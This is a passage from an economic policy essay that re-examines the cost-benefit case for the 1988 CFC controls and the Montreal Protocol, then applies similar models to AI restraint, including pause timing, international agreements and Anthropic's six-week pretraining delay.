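| HCFC equipment | $5.1–6.9 | Technicians must recover the refrigerant, and its price has doubled |
| Cooling systems in large buildings | $4.4–5.0 | Owners refit or replace equipment and add safety devices |
| Shops and restaurants | $3.0–5.4 | Owners convert most of their equipment |

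HCFCs are related chemicals that do less damage to ozone and that governments are phasing out more slowly.

Lieberman was right that ordinary people would notice the cost. Before the controls, CFC-12 sold for less than $1 a pound wholesale. By 1994 it cost $8 to $10, and drivers could no longer buy small cans to refill their own air conditioners. The increase was about $11 to $14 a kilogram in 1985 dollars, at least twice the $5.48 the EPA had projected for 1998 in its slow scenario. But by then companies could produce only a quarter of their 1986 output, while the EPA had assumed they could produce half.

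Lieberman also had a good argument about energy. The EPA, the Department of Energy and manufacturers had found little or no increase in energy use, but they had compared new CFC-free equipment with old CFC equipment. The relevant comparison was with the CFC equipment that manufacturers would have designed by then. Lieberman's range allowed for no increase at all, and its high end is the midpoint of a hypothetical estimate.

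The total still overstates what the country lost, because much of what drivers paid was a transfer. A car might need three pounds of CFC-12, which retailed for up to $20 a pound, so the higher price would account for as much as $57 of the extra $100 to $150 per service. Part of that went to the government through a tax on CFCs that Congress had passed in 1989, much as DeCanio had recommended. The 1994 rate was $4.35 a pound, which would raise about $780 million on the 180 million pounds that companies could produce that year.

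Lieberman's estimate for small businesses also contains an arithmetic mistake. He assumed that 200,000 of them would spend $250 to $500 each, which comes to $50 million to $100 million, not the $500 million to $1 billion in his total. His fears about reliability were speculative too, since manufacturers had introduced the new car air conditioners only two years earlier.

Other forecasts were lower than Lieberman's, which works out to $4.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year for the United States, not counting foams or solvents. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost of a phaseout at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. These figures imply that other countries together would spend only about twice as much as the United States, so including foreign costs would do little to change the conclusion about the treaty.

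Even Lieberman's highest figure would not reverse the EPA's conclusion. If Americans paid $9.9 billion every year until 2075, the present value would be about $240 billion in 1985 dollars at the RIA's 2 percent discount rate. The EPA estimated benefits about 15 times as large.

Lieberman disputed the benefits too, arguing in 1994 that instruments had detected no increase in ultraviolet radiation at ground level. He later wrote in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the threat was far less serious than officials had claimed. But the EPA had expected most of the deaths among people born in 2030 or later, so the absence of visible damage in 1994 was weak evidence against its forecast.

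His complaint that costs never became an important factor in the debate is wrong about 1987, when the cabinet asked for a cost-benefit analysis and the EPA began preparing a detailed one. It is fairer about 1992, when, by his account, no senator seriously discussed the cost of moving the deadline to an earlier date.

### The world without a treaty

Atmospheric scientists have since simulated what would have happened if nobody had controlled CFCs. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* summarizes several of these studies. Their models represent the chemistry and climate of the whole atmosphere together, so a loss of ozone can change temperatures and winds, which then affect the ozone. The EPA's 1988 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air.

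Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published the best-known simulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They assumed that chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals would grow by 3 percent a year until 2065, and found that the world would have lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The EPA had projected a loss of 4.6 percent by 2025 and 15.7 percent by 2050.

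Newman's team assumed slightly faster growth than the EPA, but part of the difference comes from chemistry. In their simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere falls almost to zero in the 2050s because the air becomes cold enough for the reactions on particles that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. The EPA's model did not include those reactions, so it probably underestimated how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy.

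Scientists can test only part of this work directly. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes a comparison of two simulations, one with the treaty and one without it, with ultraviolet measurements from 17 sites between the Arctic and the South Pole. The measured changes from 1996 to 2018 were small or statistically insignificant, which matched the simulation with the treaty but not the one without it. This is good evidence that the models describe the atmosphere well, but it cannot show how fast CFC use would have grown without controls.

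### The EPA's estimate of 2020

The EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) estimated that the Montreal Protocol, with its later amendments, would prevent 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The EPA's website still referred readers to that report in 2026.

The agency no longer calculates ozone loss from a simplified chemical model. It uses the relationship between chlorine and ozone that instruments recorded in the 1980s:

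ozone in year t = ozone in 1980 + k × (chlorine in year t − chlorine in 1980)

Here k is the change in ozone from 1980 to 1990 divided by the change in chlorine over the same decade, calculated separately for each latitude and month. The chlorine figure includes bromine, with each bromine atom counting as 60 chlorine atoms. If chlorine rises ten times as far above its 1980 level as it had by 1990, the ozone loss is also ten times as large.

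The EPA considers this straight line reasonable for the fairly small losses seen outside the polar regions. But in the no-controls case, it has to extend the line far beyond anything instruments have recorded, a weakness the 1988 estimate shared. The agency sets a minimum ozone level of 100 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer 1 millimetre thick, or about a third of the normal amount.

The 2020 estimate of 2.3 million deaths avoided looks similar to the 3.65 million that the EPA in 1988 expected treaty-like controls to prevent, but the causes are very different. Melanoma accounts for 1.5 million of the deaths avoided in the 2020 estimate, compared with about 211,000 of the 3.7 million additional deaths in the 1988 no-controls case.

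The comparison depends most on the fatality rate for nonmelanoma skin cancers. The 1988 figures imply that about 2 percent of the additional cases would be fatal, while the 2020 figures imply less than 0.2 percent. At the 1988 rate, the 432 million nonmelanoma cancers in the newer estimate would cause more than 8 million deaths. The 1988 rate was far too high by the EPA's later figures, but the agency now expects many more cancers, both melanoma and nonmelanoma. These changes partly cancel out, so the similar death totals are weak evidence that the original method was sound.

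In the RIA, cuts like those in the 1987 treaty prevented 98 percent of the additional deaths. In the 2020 estimate, the original treaty prevents only about 1.0 million of the 2.3 million deaths, and the later amendments prevent the other 1.3 million. By this estimate, Lee Thomas was wrong to think in 1987 that a 50 percent cut was enough, and the RIA greatly undervalued stronger controls.

Ozone depletion will continue to cause some harm even with the phaseout. The EPA expects ozone over the middle latitudes to return to its 1980 level in about 2047. Because skin cancer results from exposure over a lifetime, additional melanoma cases will peak in 2036 at about 1,000 a year, or 1.5 percent of the annual number of U.S. cases around 2010. People born in 2040 or later should have no additional cases.

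### Why the totals cannot be set side by side

Canada commissioned a study of the treaty's global costs and benefits for its tenth anniversary. Environment Canada's *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997* compared the treaty with a future in which the use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing at its historical rate. It covered the years from 1987 to 2060, roughly when the consultants expected the ozone holes to close. They projected that the treaty would prevent about 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of the number the EPA had projected for the United States alone.

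The table shows how much the studies differ in what they count.

| Estimate | Policy | People and period | Deaths avoided | Cataracts avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1988 | Close to the 1987 treaty | Americans born before 2075, over their lifetimes | 3.65 million | 18.8 million |
| Canadian study, 1997 | Treaty and its amendments to that time | Whole world, 1987–2060 | 333,500 | 129 million |
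| EPA, 2020 | Original 1987 treaty | Americans born 1890–2100, over their lifetimes | About 1.0 million | About 30 million |
| EPA, 2020 | Treaty with later amendments | Americans born 1890–2100, over their lifetimes | 2.3 million | 63 million |
| EPA, 2020 | Treaty with later amendments | Americans, 1980–2100 | 550,000 | 15 million |

The last two rows come from the same model and policy. The EPA's count of deaths falls by three-quarters if it stops in 2100, because most skin cancers come late in life. The Canadian study stopped counting in 2060, before most of the projected harm would occur.

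The no-controls cases also differ. In 1988 the EPA assumed that growth in CFC use would stop in 2050, but for its 2020 estimate it used a scenario in which emissions keep rising throughout the twenty-first century. The agency warns that its results are extremely sensitive to such assumptions.

All the EPA's estimates share some weaknesses. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* points out that the 2020 figures assume no change in how people behave in the sun, how carefully doctors look for skin cancer, or the mix of skin types in the population. The EPA compared its model with health records for the years around 2010. The model gave 8,200 melanoma deaths a year, against 8,800 in official statistics. This supports the model's estimates of ordinary skin cancer, but the no-controls case involves far higher levels of ultraviolet light.

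More data will not fully solve the problem. Harrington and his co-authors explain that an analyst looking back can observe what happened under a regulation but still has to imagine what would have happened without it. For CFCs, that imagined scenario now extends more than a century past the last year in which it resembled reality.

The 2020 estimate can be used more cautiously, to test whether the RIA's conclusion holds. If the original treaty prevents 340,000 American deaths by 2100, and each is worth at least $1.2 million at the RIA's 2 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $400 billion, or ten times the higher cost estimate of $40 billion, instead of 90 times. With the later amendments, the benefit from 550,000 deaths avoided is about $650 billion, well above the $240 billion cost implied by Lieberman's highest figure. The EPA's finding that CFC controls were worthwhile is therefore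 much more secure than its ratio of benefits to costs.

### The 1988 result under later federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets federal guidance on discounting in Circular A-4, which has changed twice since 2023. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use two rates, 3 percent, based on how people trade present against future consumption, and 7 percent, based on the return on private investment. They could add a lower rate for rules that affected future generations. In November 2023 the OMB replaced both rates with 2 percent, and slightly lower rates for effects in the distant future. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the OMB to restore the 2003 version.

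The EPA used a 2 percent discount rate in 1988, so its main result already closely follows the 2023 guidance. It did not test 3 or 7 percent, but its other tests allow a rough estimate of the results at those rates. The table, in billions of 1985 dollars, counts only the value of prevented deaths as a benefit and uses the cost estimates that assume fast adoption.

| Discount rate | Benefits of treaty-like controls | Benefits if the United States acts alone | American costs |
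|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,440 | 1,324 | 21 |
| 3% | About 1,100 | About 450 | About 13 |
| 7% | About 23 | About 13 | About 4 |

Slow adoption would roughly double the costs. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would still easily exceed the costs, whether or not other countries also adopted controls. The margin would be much smaller at 7 percent. The EPA's current standard value for preventing a death, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, is about $4 million in 1985 dollars, so using it in place of $3 million would raise all the benefits by a third.

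With the newer health estimates, it is unclear whether the benefits exceed the costs at a 7 percent discount rate. If the 340,000 deaths that the original treaty would prevent by 2100 came around 2080, preventing each would be worth about $19,000 at that rate. The total would be roughly $6 billion, compared with costs of $4 billion to $8 billion. An official who used only the 7 percent rate could reasonably reject the controls, even though they would be clearly worthwhile at 3 percent. The 2003 guidance calls for both results but includes no rule for choosing between them.

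In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting dollar values on the illnesses and deaths caused by fine particles and ground-level ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain, though it said it would still count the emissions. The change does not cover skin cancer or the stratospheric ozone layer, but the same reasoning could apply to them, since the 1988 estimates were at least as uncertain. Without any dollar value for health, the RIA's benefits would fall from $3,575 billion to the $58 billion of environmental effects that the EPA called speculative. That still exceeds the cost of $21 billion to $40 billion, but the comparison would leave out almost everything that had led the agency to propose the rule.

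Trump's January 2025 order also limits regulatory costs without regard to benefits. For each new rule, agencies must identify ten existing ones to repeal and, unless the law prevents it, offset the new rule's cost. A CFC rule with benefits 90 times its cost would need the same offsetting savings as an equally costly rule that barely broke even.

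## Applying the same reasoning to AI restraint

AI restraint means slowing, limiting or delaying the development or release of advanced AI to reduce its risks. Several writers have offered the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, drawing mostly on the treaty's diplomacy. Economists have separately built cost-benefit models of AI that resemble the EPA's in form but rest on much weaker evidence.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed national moratoria on the most advanced AI, which could become the basis for a treaty and an international consortium. It cited the CFC phaseout as a case in which governments gave up a dangerous technology for a safer one. CFC history only loosely fits the proposed sequence of national action followed by a treaty. Several countries banned CFC sprays before the treaty, but American CFC production was rising again when the United States signed.

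*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names three conditions that helped the treaty succeed: scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and financial arrangements that made joining attractive to developing countries. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately. The first two conditions were less fully met in 1987 than this account suggests, since some American agencies still disputed the ozone models and the main substitutes were not yet on the market.

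*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a narrower parallel. People who never use AI may suffer from pollution from the data centres that run it, just as people who never bought a refrigerator suffered from CFCs. This parallel concerns AI's energy use, not the catastrophes that most proposals for restraint aim to prevent.

### What a small chance of catastrophe is worth

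In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) started with the value of a statistical life, as the EPA had. American agencies now set it at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's income per person ($85,000). If that risk fell within the next two decades, spending about 5 percent of income each year to remove it could be worthwhile. Jones noted that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

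His model then asks how much to spend when spending removes only part of the risk. A society has one period, ten years in the main case, before AI either kills everyone or does not. If it spends a share x of its income on prevention, the chance of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones assumed that the risk is 1 percent, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Over ten years, this makes α equal to −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93.

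The society should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. With the model's assumption about how much people value extra consumption, this happens when:

e^(αx) = α × φδ₀ × v × (1 − x)²

The term v is the value of a life in years of consumption. Jones began with $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Allowing for ten years of ageing and a discount rate of about 1 percent lowers v to about 122. The last term reflects that giving up consumption is a greater sacrifice when people have less left. At x = 15.8 percent, both sides equal about 3.0, so Jones's answer is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. This would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

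Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Counting the welfare of one future generation raised the main result to 29.5 percent.

These shares appear to be much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. The formula seems to mix its units, because x is a share of ten years' income while v is the value of a life in single years of consumption. In matching units v would be about 12, and using that value has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten.

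| Risk of extinction without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share of GDP, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, broad spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a risk of 1 percent, the case for spending depends on counting future people, which Jones had thought unnecessary. If one future generation is given the weight he suggested, the best share to spend is a little under 3 percent of GDP.

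Cheap, effective measures could still pass the test at much lower risks. A program costing 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $850. At $10 million a life, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. The argument from small probabilities can therefore justify a program that reduces the risk only slightly, but it is weakened because nobody knows how to tell whether a program has achieved a reduction that small.

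### Whether and how fast to develop AI

Jones took AI development as given and asked how much to spend on safety. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), he had earlier asked what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for growth of 10 percent a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

A simplified calculation shows why longer lives matter so much. If V₀ is the value of a person's remaining life without AI and V₁ is its value with AI, the largest acceptable risk is:

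δ* = 1 − V₀/V₁

Suppose that people have 40 years left and value that time at 180 times their current annual consumption, or 4.5 times for each year. With the type of utility function Jones used in 2025, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only 22 percent more valuable. Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year would justify a risk of about 8 percent. If AI also doubled people's remaining lives to 80 years, the acceptable risk would be about 55 percent. This calculation includes only people already alive and leaves out the possibility of getting the same benefits later at lower risk.

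Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a far stricter limit. They modelled a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects AI to raise economic growth to 30 percent. The planner would develop AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent. If nobody could stop AI development, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove a risk of about 1 percent. This is more than the corrected version of Jones's model supports, partly because Growiec and Prettner assumed the payment would make AI completely safe.

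The acceptable risk can therefore be a fraction of 1 percent or more than 50 percent, depending on how an economist values extra consumption, longer lives and the end of humanity. Better measurements of AI systems would not settle those valuations.

Another reason for restraint is that time may reveal whether a technology is dangerous. According to Jones's summary of their *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and costs if the costs are irreversible. A simple example illustrates the reasoning. Let p be the chance that the technology is catastrophic, D the loss if it is, and b the benefit that a safe technology would bring in one year. Let q be the chance that waiting a year would expose the danger if it exists. Waiting is better when:

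p × q × D > (1 − p) × b

Suppose p is 1 percent, D is 180 years of consumption per person, and b is 5 percent of a year's consumption. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it has at least a 2.75 percent chance of exposing the danger. If people could undo the harm, they could adopt the technology at once and withdraw it when problems appeared, so waiting would be worth much less.

People may learn very little by waiting, however, if they learn about AI mainly by building and using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) modeled both kinds of learning together. They assumed that a company captures more of the gains from a technology than society does, or bears less of the harm, and that the company may know more than the regulator. They proved that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, and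 revising the limit as information arrives. This is also the only rule of its kind that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

Reagan's instructions for the ozone talks took roughly this form, scheduling a cut in CFCs to follow a scientific review. The theorem supports this type of rule but doesn't specify a particular speed. To choose the limit, a regulator would still need estimates of the benefits, the harm and the chance of each.

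### How the inputs differ from those for CFCs

The EPA could estimate how much skin cancer rose with ultraviolet exposure because millions of Americans already lived under different amounts of sunlight. Even so, the fatality rate it used for the most common skin cancers was far too high, according to its own later figures. Its conclusion still held because the benefits exceeded the costs by so much.

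Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) used a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan, an economist, called it the upper end of a range and also tested 25 percent. Jones's main case used 1 percent. A difference that large can reverse the result, especially since the effectiveness of safety spending is also a guess. In Jones's analysis, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from zero to 99 percent. The EPA, by contrast, had priced about 300 specific ways to use fewer CFCs.

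Inspecting a particular AI model does not yet solve this problem. Westover (2026) argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Judgments about risk would therefore be unprincipled and disputed, and companies under pressure to continue might get dangerous models approved. This is a good reason to distrust both precise estimates of the risk of catastrophe and confident claims that the risk is negligible.

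The losses from restraint are also of a different kind. CFC controls meant that people would pay more for refrigerants, foams and solvents, but most users could expect much the same service from substitutes. Slower AI progress could mean later medical treatments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, but he was arguing for slowing down, so he was describing a drawback of his own proposal.

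Suppose that safe AI would prevent 1 million American deaths a year, about 0.3 percent of the population. If preventing each death is worth 180 years of consumption, a year's delay in the earlier example loses the equivalent of 0.59 years of consumption instead of 0.05. To be worthwhile, waiting would then need about a 32 percent chance of exposing the danger, instead of 2.75 percent. If the chance that AI is catastrophic were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the required chance would fall to about 3 percent. Lost medical gains can therefore outweigh the benefits of delay at low estimates of the risk, but not easily at the estimates many AI researchers give.

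Some ways of reducing AI risk would cost less than a general delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents another model, in which computing power is moved from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the starting risk, without changing when new capabilities arrived. Customers would lose some services in the meantime. This is the closest equivalent in these models to a CFC substitute, but the benefit depends on an assumed rate of safety learning.

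The harm from AI could also come much sooner than the skin cancer deaths that the EPA projected, most of which were among people not yet born. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. A 7 percent discount rate reduces the value of avoiding a death by 13 percent if the death is two years away and by 99.9 percent if it is a century away. The discount rate, which dominated the CFC results, therefore matters little for AI deaths in the next few years.

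AI restraint raises a different question about future generations. Most of the Americans whose cancers the EPA counted would be born with or without CFC controls, but nobody would be born after an extinction. An analyst therefore has to decide whether preventing future lives is itself a loss. If those lives are given a very large value, reducing even a tiny risk of extinction can justify almost any cost. Jones avoided most of this problem by leaving future people out of his main result.

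An early deadline also leaves less time to correct a mistake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tested a 12-month pause during an 18-month period of rapid AI progress, with safety research continuing. The pause reduced the risk only if it began within about the first 13 months. A later pause can increase the risk in a model of this kind because people keep using a powerful and possibly dangerous system for an extra year. Delay helps only if safety improves quickly enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

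### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

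He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems. It gives a range of possible dates, and the median is the middle one. A delay in pretraining interrupts only part of the loop, because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and using existing models. If all progress had stopped for six weeks, and nothing had made up for it later, dangerous capabilities would have arrived 42 days late. A delay of two to three days is only 5 to 7 percent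 of that.

Even a complete stop might cost less than six weeks, because companies keep adding computing power. Gan's model of AI agreements, which is simpler than the AI Futures model, makes this easy to calculate. It assumes that research capacity doubles every 12 months and that reaching AI better than the top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. If research stops for the first 1.5 months, the finishing date T must satisfy:

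2^(T/12) − 2^(1.5/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1

This gives T ≈ 18.5 months. Stopping all capability research for six weeks would delay the end by only about 17 days, because researchers would do the missed work later with more computing power. The same stop just before the end would delay it by the full six weeks.

Anthropic also promised a recurring wait. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The estimated effects are larger than those of the training delay, because the wait would apply again to each new model:

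| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout rapid progress | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout rapid progress | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

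Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group to estimate when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. Using Lifland's medians, they found that a 60-day wait before using new models would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are modest because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock noted that these measures would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier argued for.

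Both sets of results come from the AI Futures model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The exact number of days depends on how that model represents research. But the general point is persuasive, because a company that delays one training run while continuing its other research is still doing most of what produces progress.

Days of delay also don't capture the whole benefit. Better security that prevents the theft of a dangerous model reduces the risk even if the model arrives on the same date. At $10 million per person, a reduction of one in a million in the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans would be worth about $3.4 billion to them. The delay might easily achieve that much, or it might achieve nothing, and no available measurement can show which. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training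 runs.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought that even the promised waiting period was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 instead of stopping. The comparison is fair if a catastrophe is likely at any speed close to the current one. If the risk depends mainly on whether developers finish particular safety work in time, a short delay could matter more than the comparison implies.

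### Acting alone when rivals continue

In its US-only case, the EPA assumed that American CFC controls would not push production abroad or help other countries reduce their own production. Both effects are likely to be stronger for AI. Customers, researchers and investors can move quickly to a rival company, and a rival a few months behind may take the lead.

Leakage can also weaken the case for AI restraint more than the case for CFC controls. Each kilogram of CFC avoided reduced ozone loss, so American cuts still helped even if other countries' increases offset part of them. But a single AI developer might cause a catastrophe. If a rival builds the same dangerous system a month later with the same safeguards, the first company's restraint may only delay the danger by a month.

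A delay by one company could even make the world less safe if its rival is more careless. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gave an example in which development has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance if another company does. Suppose that Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and that a delay raises its chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. The gain disappears if the delay lowers its chance of finishing first to about 36 percent. The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which any leading company may believe about itself. If they are equally safe, losing first place does not reduce safety.

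The AI Futures Project's estimate weakens this objection in the case of the six-week delay. If the delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days of progress, rivals gain very little from it. The delay would then be a poor way to gain time, but it could improve security with fairly little loss of progress. The commercial loss could still be larger if the delay postponed the sale of a new model by six weeks.

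Restraint in one country can also slow development in others, the reverse of leakage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The American models whose outputs Chinese developers train on would be less capable, and the methods and models they could steal would be less advanced.

Gan's model gives this effect a size. It assumes that a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Matching those figures requires 81 percent of the follower's early progress to come from the leader's work. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and slows down, so the leader can pause for longer than its original lead. Gan simulated the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies:

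| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

In the simulation, a year's pause by the leader alone achieves nearly all the risk reduction of a joint pause, whereas the EPA attributed only 38 percent of the treaty's benefits to American CFC cuts alone. But the pause would use up the leader's entire lead. The case for acting alone also depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development safely, perhaps because that country can then defend the world against other systems. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and without the assumption, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7.

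Gan treats the choice between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, which the EPA's figures suggest CFC control was not for the United States. The payoffs to each country in Gan's main example are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, though both prefer a joint pause to a race. Gan assumed the values that produce this result and acknowledges that no evidence guides them. In the example, a country values control over AI at four times the other benefits of survival. If it valued control at less than twice those benefits, with the other values unchanged, it would do better to pause whatever its rival did. The AI case would then resemble the CFC case as the EPA estimated it. The disagreement over acting alone is thus partly about how much a country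 would lose if its rival controlled advanced AI.

Amodei thinks this loss would be very great. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he objected that Amodei had asserted but not shown that careful development could make the risks very small.

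In July 2026, 1,386 people who work for AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The CEA had given a similar reason in 1987 for supporting a treaty but not separate American controls on CFCs.

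An AI agreement would be harder to maintain than the Montreal Protocol, because a country might gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. In Gan's model, cheating becomes more rewarding during a pause because computing power continues to grow. A follower that would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start would need only 5.7 months after two years. With Gan's example values, both countries would willingly keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the beginning. The precision of these figures comes from the equations, not from any knowledge of real governments, but the effect of growing computing power does not depend on the exact numbers.

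Restraint by one country could still be useful if it made an agreement more likely, as American CFC cuts might have done. Lifland hopes that an American pause in AI research would have this effect. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China still refused to negotiate a slowdown, he would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead.
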